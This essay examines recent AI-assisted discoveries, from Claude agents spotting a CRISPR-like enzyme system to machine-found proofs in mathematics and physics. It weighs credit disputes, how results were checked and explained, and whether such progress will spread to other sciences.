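Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. A long row of repeated DNA lies next to the gene for an enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports that the agents worked for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions without human input. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent people 19 reports. One agent noticed a repeating pattern "by eye" while reading raw DNA near an unusual enzyme. It counted the copies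 and checked whether anyone had already described a similar system before reporting the pattern.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs look only for features people chose in advance, and so miss other anomalies. Of the six cases, this one comes closest to curiosity, because the agent noticed and investigated something nobody had described to it. But people had asked for new systems of this general kind, and Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory tests. The tests showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but have not yet shown that the enzyme is active.

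Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If the two groups worked independently, their agreement is further evidence that the pattern is real.

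### What the machines contributed

| Case | Who posed the question | What the machine produced | How others checked it | Who could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Biologists | Predicted shapes of about 200 million proteins | Laboratory measurements | Nobody has extracted a full theory |
| Unit distance | Erdős | A counterexample with a written proof | Outside mathematicians read the proof | The mathematicians who simplified it |
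| Jacobian conjecture | Keller; Mathew prompted the AI work | A formula | A short calculation and proof assistants | Mathematicians, apart from one step |
| Navier–Stokes | The Clay Institute | A proof that speeds can become infinite | A proof assistant | OpenAI, which describes the mechanism |
| Yang–Mills | The Clay Institute | A proof that the theory is well defined | A proof assistant and five experts | Experts who traced the earlier work behind it |
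| Enzyme system | Anthropic's scientists, in broad terms | A report of an unusual pattern in DNA | Laboratory tests of the RNAs | Nobody yet knows its function |

Unlike OLIVAW's skill at Othello, the mathematical results are symbolic knowledge that readers can check line by line, correct and use in other work. For instance, when Sawin read the unit distance proof, he saw that one prime was enough where the model had used several, and the published version became simpler. A machine that produces such proofs has added to mathematical knowledge, regardless of who chose the problem.

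The AI systems also made some important decisions themselves. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, observed that the model spent most of its reasoning on the unit distance problem trying to build a counterexample, though experts believed there was none. Choosing how to approach a given problem is a form of agency, and a model trained to solve problems evidently had some. This supports the view that agency can develop along with intelligence, at least within a question someone else has set.

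It is harder to say how deep the discoveries were. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, at first thought that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture and wondered if it might soon "be all over for mathematicians". He was relieved to learn that it had disproved it, because a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest adequate hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

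2^k + t,

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. By this measure, using many agents helps less than one might expect. If 10,000 agents each try different hints, they make up for only log₂ 10,000, or about 13, missing bits. Agents that share good ideas, as OpenAI's did, can do better than this.

The hints for the unit distance problem could be quite short: look for a counterexample, generalise the known construction, and try larger and larger number systems while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture would need much longer hints. But Gowers would have recommended the AI's paper to a leading journal without hesitation, and he expects AI to produce solutions that are harder to explain away.

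The credit disputes don't show that the machines only copied. Human mathematicians also build on published ideas, and combining ideas from distant fields can be a real discovery. But a human author who fails to cite a related paper may never have read it, whereas a language model may have trained on it. Wood therefore thinks mathematicians need to agree on how to cite earlier work when ideas come from AI. Victor Wang, another of the nine, asks whether mathematicians who put their papers online for free also want AI to have free use of them. It is also hard to judge how much a machine added to its sources when those sources are unclear.

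### Who chooses the problems

People chose all the mathematical problems in the table. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, notes that human mathematicians follow their curiosity to a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

An AI can work through lists of open problems instead of judging for itself which problems are worth solving, as long as good lists exist. Mathematicians spent decades working out which questions to include, and a machine that only solved them would eventually run out. Good researchers also use a solution to find new questions. After the unit distance disproof, it was Sawin who asked whether the method could help with two related problems, and found serious obstacles in both.

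OpenAI said in its unit distance announcement that people choose the problems that matter and decide what to pursue next. Gowers expects this to change, and thinks AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. None of the five results in mathematics and physics tests that prediction, because people supplied the question or target for each one.

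Published successes also don't show how often the systems fail, so they are a poor measure of reliability. Wood points out that the unit distance paper doesn't show all the times an AI has wrongly claimed a proof. When OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems in September, Navier–Stokes was the only one they solved in that effort, though even that is extraordinary.

### Correct proofs that people don't understand

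A proof assistant can confirm that a proof is valid without helping anyone understand it. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge verified an AI-generated proof about the Euler equations on August 22, then worked around the clock to understand it and make it readable. People may take longer to learn from a result than machines take to find it.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded with experimental rules for 2027. Its program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must therefore include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI but can submit no more than five papers, which appear publicly under their names. The public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions* (2026), had 1,665 papers in November, compared with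 about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

Under the video rule, a correct paper isn't enough to show that its author understands the work. People can rehearse an explanation, so the rule can't ensure that the author understands every step, but it makes it harder to submit work that no author can explain at all.

Results also vary in how much they teach people. Bloom gives a "moderated yes" on whether the disproof of the unit distance conjecture improved our understanding of geometry. The disproof showed that number theory has more to contribute than experts had suspected, but it didn't provide the powerful geometric tools that a proof would probably have required. By contrast, Tao's account of the Jacobian example gives readers an idea they can use, which the formula alone did not.

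Proofs that people don't understand still count as knowledge, because mathematicians can rely on them. But scientists also want explanations, and people did much of the explaining in these cases, which is a problem for the claim that intelligence is enough. This may change, since Shankar found OpenAI's unit distance paper quite well written, and a model that can help Tao with an explanation may later be able to write one itself.

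### Whether other sciences will follow

Two publications from November 2026 contain very different interpretations of AI's recent progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations.

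The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but changed his mind largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

Verifiable tasks suit AI well because a reliable check makes many attempts worthwhile. If one attempt in 1,000 is right, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten right answers, and a proof assistant can pick them out. An imperfect check lets some wrong answers through, and more attempts won't raise the share of accepted answers that are right.

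However, an objective score doesn't by itself make a task easy. In Epoch AI's research test, agents had a numerical target but still couldn't match a training method people had invented. Each attempt required an expensive experiment, and luck could improve the score. In mathematics, by contrast, checks are cheap and reliable as well as objective.

Patel's expectation has some historical support, since experts' views of what AI couldn't do in mathematics became outdated within months. Models may also learn habits from mathematics that help elsewhere, such as persisting with an unpopular approach. But experimental science can be different, as the enzyme discovery shows. The agents found the pattern in less than a day, yet its function was still unknown in early October, after laboratory tests.
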